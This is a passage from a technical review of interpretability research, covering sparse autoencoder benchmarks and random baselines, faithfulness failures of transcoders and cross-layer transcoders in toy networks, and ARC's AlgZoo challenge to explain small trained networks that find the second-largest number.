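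The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because language models are expected to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. The benchmark has two main recovery scores. One pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. The other treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and reports F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

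Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest on both measures, with a best F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because a latent counts as active whenever its value is above zero, while each classifier had a threshold tuned on labelled data.

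Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on recovery. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 and kept 25 latents active. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. More overlap worsened reconstruction for every other design but improved it for Matching Pursuit, even as its recovery scores fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction.

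A rough calculation shows how this could work. Among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best match to an arbitrary vector removes about 5% of its squared length. In 1,536 dimensions it removes less than 1%. Over 25 steps, the total removed is roughly three-quarters in 256 dimensions and a fifth in 1,536, even though none of the directions is a correct feature. The other designs choose all their latents at once, so they can't adapt each choice to what the earlier ones left over.

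### High explained variance, few features

Korznikov and colleagues gave their autoencoders easier conditions in some respects. Their 3,200 features were independent, and each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and the correct target of 20 active latents. On a dataset where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

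In the second dataset, firing probabilities ranged from about 6% down to 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rarely it occurs. Given the distribution of firing probabilities, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK's result is therefore much better than it sounds for describing typical activations, but still bad for finding rare features, which might include the ones a safety researcher cares about.

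Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. This isn't obvious, because they crowd 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions. A feature and its closest neighbour have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.37, more than twice that in SynthSAEBench. Still, TopK scored almost perfectly on the first dataset, so the directions could be learned despite the crowding, at least when all features were equally common.

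### Random baselines on real activations

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that could learn less. They randomised parts of the autoencoder, rather than the language model as Heap and colleagues had done. One version has a frozen decoder, whose directions stay random. Another has a frozen encoder, so random weights largely determine what activates each latent. The third has a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

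They trained these versions on the language model Gemma-2-2B. They measured interpretability using written descriptions of the latents, much as Heap and colleagues did. The baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. The probing score measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

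| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Neither the frozen-decoder baseline nor the soft-frozen one matches trained autoencoders on both probing and editing. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the baselines as matching, with 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing against 0.72 on each for trained autoencoders, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across two language models and two designs, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

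The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its directions can move partway toward true features. A direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a true feature at right angles to that start satisfies the constraint, and its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6. Random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has practically no chance of starting close enough to an arbitrary feature to reach it exactly, but this doesn't rule out partial learning. When they tightened the constraint from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with the directions completely frozen it was about 0.55, so some of the editing performance seems to depend on learned directions.

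Even so, a sparse autoencoder with entirely random decoder directions came within 0.03 of the trained one on probing. At least one of the 73,728 latents is likely to track a given concept by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence that training found the concept. The same baselines could test transcoders, but Korznikov and colleagues did not try this.

### Intervening on recovered features

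A latent can have the right direction and still not respond to its feature, as in the absorption example. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested for this by intervening on latents. Bal trained a toy model with 32 features and 8 dimensions, which stored 22 of the features and dropped the rest, then trained two TopK autoencoders on its activations: a good one with 4 active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. For each feature, Bal switched off the matching latent while the feature was present and forced the latent on while the feature was absent.

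The good autoencoder recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matching latent never activated when the feature was present. The same was true of 3 of the 18 features that the poor autoencoder recovered. The abstract's much higher figure, "up to 77%" of recovered features, comes from an earlier run. It counts 17 of all 22 matched pairs, including pairs that fell below 0.90.

The two silent latents in the good autoencoder come from the toy model's pairs of opposite features. If features 1 and 8 point in opposite directions, a latent along feature 1 has a cosine similarity of nearly −1 with feature 8. This counts as a near-perfect match if the sign is ignored, but the latent responds only to feature 1. Switching the latent off has no effect on feature 8, but forcing it to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, raises feature 8 in the model's output. Bal concludes that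 a feature can be impossible to monitor through a latent and still easy to steer with it.

The matching procedure, not the autoencoder, may have caused these cases. Latents can't be negative, so if the autoencoder reconstructs feature 8 at all, it must use other latents. The audit covers only the closest match, so it would miss them. A score that kept the sign would not have paired feature 8 with this latent. The audit is good evidence against the unsigned score, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder failed to learn the feature.

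Bal also tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, estimating their directions from example sentences. Only seven concepts had a matching latent at a lower threshold of 0.5. The matching latent for one of them never responded, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Whether generated data is the easier test

SynthSAEBench calls its benchmark a "lower-bound test" because an autoencoder that fails when every feature is a linear direction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Failures on the benchmark can't be explained by features that are not single directions, which is a common defence of sparse autoencoders when they fail on language models. (The circles in the modular-addition networks, for example, each take up two dimensions.) The derivations above also show that absorption and mixing come from the loss, so they can occur even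 when every feature is a direction.

This argument fails, though, if the generated data is harder in some respect than a real model's activations. In the toy model, training places features that occur together at right angles where it can. SynthSAEBench chooses its directions without regard to which features occur together, so they may interfere more than they would in a trained network of the same size. The amount of overlap is also partly a guess. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that it matches the overlap Gemma-2-2B would have with a billion features, but nobody knows how many features that model has. They acknowledge that they don't know how to set such quantities realistically.

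They also argue that results on the benchmark carry over to language models, because it reproduces several patterns known from those models. In both settings, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally, and trained classifiers detect concepts better than latents do. This agreement is encouraging, but the patterns were known beforehand, and the paper compares them only qualitatively.

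The rankings also depend on how people train and score the autoencoders. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on SynthSAEBench with their own settings, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. The original SynthSAEBench comparison left out plain TopK and used an improved training method for Matryoshka that leaves fewer latents unused. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions remained competitive with the trained one.

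The work on the number of active latents offers better evidence, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso developed their measure on generated data and then tested it on language models. They measured the average similarity between latents, which should rise when too few are active, because latents then mix features and point in more similar directions. On the generated data, the similarity was lowest at the true number, 11. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once fewer than about 200 latents were active, and performance on more than 100 probing tasks peaked at about the same point. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100 active latents. The measure is less helpful for detecting too many active latents, since one of the Gemma curves stayed almost flat over a wide range above 200.

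## An absolute-value layer and a Boolean network as tests of transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how a layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits through feed-forward layers.

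If an autoencoder's latents are understandable and add up to the activation, they give a valid account of what it contains. A transcoder replaces a layer, so its latents also imply an account of how the layer computes its output, and that account can be wrong even when every output is right. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits to having underappreciated how radical the change from autoencoders to transcoders was.

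Training limits how far a transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the model's, because the transcoder has to match the true output of every layer with a single non-linear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to produce the same memory contents after each step would probably be the same algorithm. Olah's example shows that a transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the model's despite this constraint.

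### A memorised input

The layer in the example takes the absolute value of each input, which two ReLU units per dimension compute exactly:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each input number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly these two latents per dimension. (Olah used a sparsity penalty that levels off as a latent's activity grows, so it roughly counts active latents. The standard penalty gave messier results with duplicate latents.)

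Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, setting them to p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder grew a latent that recognises p and writes p:

p × ReLU(λp·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, this latent equals 1 at p and is off unless the first three inputs add up to more than 2. The ordinary latents for those three inputs now have to stay off at p, and Olah found that training had rotated them so that they did. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃) is off at p but still returns 0.7 at (0.7, 0, 0). The table shows the first three dimensions for a transcoder built this way.

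| Transcoder | Active latents at p | Output at p | Output at (0.9, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism as the layer | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| With the memorising latent | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The memorising version uses two fewer active latents whenever p occurs. If p makes up a fraction r of the data and each active latent adds a penalty of s, this lowers the average penalty by 2rs per input. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether such latents form. However, the rotated latents make errors on other inputs. At (0, −0.5, 0), the latents for x₁ and x₃ would each wrongly return 0.3.

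A transcoder can therefore memorise something that the model did not only if its training data repeats an input and its training penalises activity. Transcoders for language models usually meet both conditions, since web text contains many repeated passages and transcoders are designed to be sparse. However, language models also memorise passages, and a latent that memorises the same passage as the model would be faithful.

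To detect these latents, Olah projects the vector a latent writes at p onto the direction of p, then subtracts the vector's largest component. Negative results count as zero. The memorising latent writes (1, 1, 1), so it scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. An ordinary latent writes (1, 0, 0) and scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. Olah calls the measure crude, and it requires knowing which input to check.

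### Matching Jacobians

The Jacobian of a layer is the table of all its output-to-input gradients. At p, the memorising transcoder has the right output but the wrong Jacobian:

| | Gradients in the layer | Gradients in the memorising transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Each output depends only on its own input in the layer, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. Olah therefore proposes adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians, which is 6 here, to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take an enormous amount of compute, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, although the three ordinary latents stayed slightly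 rotated.

The remedy works because a ReLU layer's Jacobian is a sum over its active units, each contributing its output weights times its input weights. Reordering the units or doubling a unit's input weights while halving its output weights leaves this sum unchanged. The Jacobian is therefore unaffected by weight differences that don't change the mechanism. Comparing Jacobians across many inputs also shows which units are active together.

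A transcoder can keep the penalty low by using latents that have steep gradients but barely activate. At x₁ = 1, for example, ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99) is 0.01. With an output weight of 0.01, this latent adds 0.0001 to the output but 1 to the gradient. It barely increases a penalty on total activity, but would add one to a count of active latents. Olah reports that the penalty that levels off helps for this reason.

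Superposition is a reason not to require a transcoder's Jacobian to match the model's exactly. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, Olah expects the model's Jacobian to have one strong direction for the active feature and nine weak ones for the others. A transcoder that matched all ten directions would be copying side effects of superposition.

Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like something a colleague shares in a few minutes at a lab meeting. The example shows that transcoders can be unfaithful, but it doesn't show how common this is.

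Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compared Jacobians in an 18-layer language model and found that transcoders seemed to become less faithful as they got larger. The replacement they were proposing did better. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of one layer of Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents that closely copied single neurons, and the remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05.

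A score of 0.3 is less damning than it sounds, because sparsity alone limits how high the score can be. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents, which averages 47 in this case. If the layer's Jacobian were equally strong in all 2,560 directions, no transcoder with 47 active latents could score above 0.14. The actual limit depends on how uneven the Jacobian is. It is more telling that, in late layers, keeping only the original layer's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

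Transcoders do better when the layer is sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests them on a transformer whose feed-forward layers use eight units per token, so the true units are known. Transcoders beat sparse autoencoders on every measure in every configuration, even though they have the harder task of predicting an output they aren't given. However, the dictionary was exactly the size of the true set of units, and nobody knows that size for an ordinary language model.

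### Two steps rewritten as one

The transcoders discussed so far each write to a single layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. Language models often repeat a feature from layer to layer, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent all the copies with one latent. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents in layer 1. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

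Ameisen and colleagues noticed a drawback of the cross-layer version in the same example. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds of latent then reinforce each other. The cross-layer version does not show this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the model itself works that way.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested the problem on a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

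e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The last neuron is 1 only if both pairs differ.

They trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders both reproduced the outputs perfectly, and the per-layer version computed i from e, f, g and h, as the network does. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer version used no second-layer latents at all. Eight first-layer latents formed a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected pairs that did not differ and cancelled the outputs that should be off. A simple formula shows how i can be computed in one step:

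i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each term recognises one of the four true inputs. A researcher reading this circuit would conclude that i doesn't depend on e, f, g or h, but in the real network, cutting the connection between the two layers leaves i at zero for every input.

### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

Once a latent is active, training penalizes it little for writing to another layer. The sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues multiplies a latent's activity by the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its output vectors. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N. Writing to 16 layers therefore incurs at most four times the penalty of writing to one, whereas using 16 separate latents would incur 16 times the penalty. TopK designs don't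 penalize the extra output vectors at all.

A shallow circuit usually needs more latents in total, which should discourage the shortcut. With n pairs instead of two, the network would need 2n + 1 neurons, but the one-step formula would need 2ⁿ terms. For ten pairs, that is 21 neurons against 1,024 terms. However, the penalty applies only to active latents, so a large dictionary may have room for the lookup table. The toy transcoder had room, with 32 latents per layer for 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger problems.

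The learned shortcut was also not especially sparse. It used one active latent for inputs that make the expression true and two or three for the rest, while the network's neurons average 1.25 active per input. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lange and colleagues standardised the outputs, so the target for an inactive neuron is no longer zero. But it suggests that the toy model is better evidence that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step than that the sparsest solution always skips one.

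### Would unusual inputs reveal the difference?

A reader suggested running the replacement on inputs other than 1 and −1, because they saw faithfulness as a matter of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on other data, but said that matching outputs would not be enough, since two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. The reader answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

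The one-step formula supports Lange's point. It agrees with the network's i at every input between −1 and 1, including fractions. At (1, −1, 1, −0.5), for example, both give 0.5. They differ only outside this range, such as at (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), where the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0. The transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained may well differ from the network at less extreme inputs. Olah's memorising latent is easier to detect, because the output is wrong even at (0.9, 1, 1).

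Even in the normal range, the one-step formula would mislead someone who wanted to monitor or disable an intermediate step, because it implies that disabling e and g would not affect i.

### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 Small. In a cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder, but they were spread fairly evenly across layers with the per-layer transcoders. The Gemma comparison is weaker because the two sets of transcoders came from different developers.

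They also examined how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders contained latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and changing their strength made the model predict "selling" instead. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like pure memorisation. They concede that the model may use a lookup table here, but the effect of changing the latents' strength makes this less likely, since it shows that a general verb feature can affect the prediction.

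Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found a more moderate pattern in Qwen3-8B, where the early layers get more than their share of active latents but don't do all of the computation. They let a cross-layer transcoder distribute 360 active latents freely over 36 layers. The last layer received an average of 0.9, and the third received 13.8 although its output was easy to reconstruct, which they attribute to the ease of writing to later layers. But the largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the region where reconstruction was hardest.

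Shabalin and Piotrowski report that in two other cross-layer transcoders, the more a latent writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They consider this a preliminary sign of unfaithfulness. It could also reflect features that the model actually builds over several layers, which cross-layer transcoders are designed to capture.

Interventions on the model are a more direct test. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on other latents and the influence predicted by their circuits. When they made the same change in the model and in the replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The circuits are therefore more trustworthy for short-range effects than for long chains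 of effects.

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to penalize a latent separately for each layer it writes to, so that writing to N layers incurs N times the penalty of writing to one. They had not tested it, and a practitioner who tried a similar penalty on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts but still allow the two-layer one in the Boolean network.

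## Networks that find the second-largest number

Unlike the hand-set Boolean network, trained networks have no mechanism known in advance, and even tiny ones are difficult to analyze completely. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained recurrent networks and transformers, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and the largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

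ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read n numbers and report the position of the second-largest. A recurrent network reads one number at a time and uses the same weights at every step. It keeps d hidden values, h, which start at zero:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Ahₜ + Bxₜ)

logits = Chₙ

The number the network reads at step t is xₜ, starting from x₀. The matrix C turns the final hidden values into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The network has d(d + n + 1) weights in total.

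### Two neurons, two numbers

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC wrote down a network with two neurons, u and v, that finds it every time:

new u = ReLU(x − u + v)

new v = ReLU(−x + u − v)

logits = (u − v, v − u)

| Input | u, v after the first number | u, v after the second | Logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | Second position |
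| (1, 2) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | First position |

After the network reads the first number, u − v equals x₀, whether x₀ is positive or negative. The second step therefore gives u = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and v = ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so u is active when x₁ is larger and v is active when x₀ is larger.

Training produced a messier network of the same size, with 10 weights. ARC first rescaled its neurons, which doesn't change what it computes, so that the weights on x became 1 and −1. The network then has the form

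new u = ReLU(x − pu + qv)

new v = ReLU(−x + ru − sv)

where p and s lie between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. Let Δ be the second logit minus the first. It equals cv − du for two positive numbers c and d, so the network picks the second position when Δ is positive. If x₀ is positive, there are three cases:

| Second number | Neurons on | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Below px₀ | v | c(rx₀ − x₁) |
| Between px₀ and rx₀ | u and v | (cr + dp)x₀ − (c + d)x₁ |
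| Above rx₀ | u | −d(x₁ − px₀) |

Negative values of x₀ give three more cases of the same kind, so Δ is linear on each of six regions of the plane. When only one neuron is on, the answer is always right, because v alone makes Δ positive and u alone makes it negative. Errors can occur only where both neurons are on, and the network is exactly right there if the coefficients cr + dp and c + d are equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

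If c = d = 1, p = 0.7 and r = 1.301, then Δ = 2.001x₀ − 2x₁, and the network switches its answer at x₁ = 1.0005x₀ instead of x₁ = x₀. On the input (1, 1.0003), it picks the second position, although the first number is smaller.

A line whose slope differs from 1 by 1/2,048 makes an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian with the line x₀ = x₁. The inputs that produce wrong answers fill two slivers of that angle, one for positive x₀ and one for negative. ARC draws the inputs from a standard Gaussian, so every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the slivers take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π. The expected error rate is therefore about one in 13,000 inputs, very close to the rate ARC measured.

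### Estimates of accuracy deduced from the weights

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its accuracy by deduction from its weights. Researchers can check such an estimate without knowing the true mechanism, because they can measure the accuracy to any precision by running the network on enough random inputs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has no formal definition of "deduction" but illustrates the idea with an example. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output over 2ⁿ possible inputs is 0, but the output is 1 on each of the 100 inputs checked. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A deductive estimate can count only the inputs it has checked, so it should be 100/2ⁿ unless there is some structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs.

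ARC compares the squared error of an estimate with that of random sampling at equal compute. If the true accuracy is a, estimating it from N random inputs gives an expected squared error of a(1 − a)/N. For a 432-weight network that ARC also studied, with 95.3% accuracy, 1,000 samples give a typical error of 0.7 percentage points and take about 3 million multiplications. A deduced estimate has to be at least as accurate with the same amount of arithmetic. Because an estimate for a single network could be close by luck, ARC averages the error over copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

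ARC conjectures that some deductive method can always match sampling if it has suitable advice about the network's structure. For the two-neuron network, a deductive method calculated the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000 using a handful of operations. Sampling would need tens of thousands of samples to be that precise.

### Counting surprise

ARC's second measure asks how surprising the network's performance remains once someone has the explanation. An event with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total has two parts:

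total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the facts that the explanation takes from the network without explaining them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs adds one bit, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, but an OR gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. The complete explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

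On this measure, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

For the trained two-neuron network, ARC counts as follows:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient of Δ is larger in each region with one neuron on | 4 |
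| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in both regions with two neurons on | 22 |

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise is left over because the error rate follows from these facts. However, the third row looks redundant because in a region with one neuron on, the ratio of the coefficients is p, q, r or s, and the second row already includes the comparison of each of these with 1. Without the third row, the total is 36 bits.

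Four bits make little difference to the conclusion, which is imprecise anyway. ARC defines a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into the network. If one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would work this well, finding one takes 40 bits of selection. ARC did not measure this amount, but argues that a total of 40 is plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The count also depends on what one treats as a random choice. For example, counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that the gate could only have been an AND or an OR.

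### Four neurons, then sixteen

ARC's analysis of the two-neuron network checks the linear regions one by one, which soon becomes impossible for larger networks. The sign of the first number determines which neurons are on at the first step, and at every later step each neuron can be on or off. The table gives the resulting upper limit on the number of on/off patterns. Many never occur (the smallest network uses six of its eight), but the number that do still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

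| Neurons | Numbers read | Weights | Accuracy | Possible on-off patterns | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 512 | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | About 4 × 10⁴³ | No |

For the four-neuron network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking similar regions separately. The resulting estimate of the network's accuracy was about as good as one from sampling with the same compute. ARC is less sure that its understanding is complete as measured by surprise accounting. The analysis was good enough to design a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

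With sixteen neurons, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job instead. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the rest of the network, and their updates are approximately

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Their sum is the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 gives the distance from the latest number up to the maximum. Neuron 6 gives the same distance with the previous number left out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. On the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, the idealised neurons take these values:

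| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 3, so neuron 6 shows 1 where neuron 7 shows 3. Maxima that leave out one number are useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima with 22 neurons and is 99% accurate.

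The trained network has only 16 neurons, but ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built one. Five had weights sparse enough to analyse, but most of the other eleven had many strong connections. ARC also did not track the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons get more complicated. As a result, it had no good estimate of the network's accuracy. It says that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

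### Later attempts

Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the signal neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step is approximately a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. This formula explained 99.2% of the variance, though nearer 95% on some subsets. The reader only partly understood how the network's weights produce this pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which is the output the task requires.

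The other reader, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy. In Keane's account, the hidden values move along a spiral as the network processes its input, and the output weights convert the angle into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step. With that pattern fixed, the remaining computation is linear, with a separate matrix for each pair of positions.

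A commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane's next comment included the matrices but no estimate. Keane's formula also takes only the two largest numbers as input, and the network got every answer right when Keane set the other eight to zero. The network's errors on ordinary sequences, 4.7% of its answers, therefore depend on the eight numbers that the formula omits.

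No later paper appears to have met the challenge, and ARC's own published progress has been on networks with random weights. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method for plain layered networks that carries an approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. Over a wide range of compute budgets, it estimated the average output of random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units more accurately than sampling did. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. Each of these networks has about 328,000 weights, so the difficulty of the 432-weight network clearly doesn't come from its number of weights.

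The method treats the activations as Gaussian and then tracks the simplest deviations from that. Training can make particular complicated deviations important, and the method would miss them. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists narrow networks, very deep networks and trained weights as open problems. The 432-weight network is both narrow and trained, and it applies the same weights ten times in a row. ARC expects repeated weights to make even random recurrent networks much harder to handle. Its public contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but only for random layered networks.

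### Does interpretability need this much?

Researchers already have a useful description of what neuron 2 does, and they can test it by changing the neuron's value and observing the output. Under ARC's standard, that description counts only if it improves an estimate of the network's accuracy. An estimate could also meet the standard without helping anyone understand the network. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be formal objects that an algorithm would read, possibly as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

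ARC's standard is less strict than proof. A proof that a network reaches some accuracy has to allow for the worst possible interaction between its parts, including interactions that hardly matter, and ARC thinks this is unworkable for large networks. ARC's estimates instead assume that parts don't interact unless someone has pointed out that they do. On a small transformer trained to find the largest number in a list, these estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds other researchers had proved.

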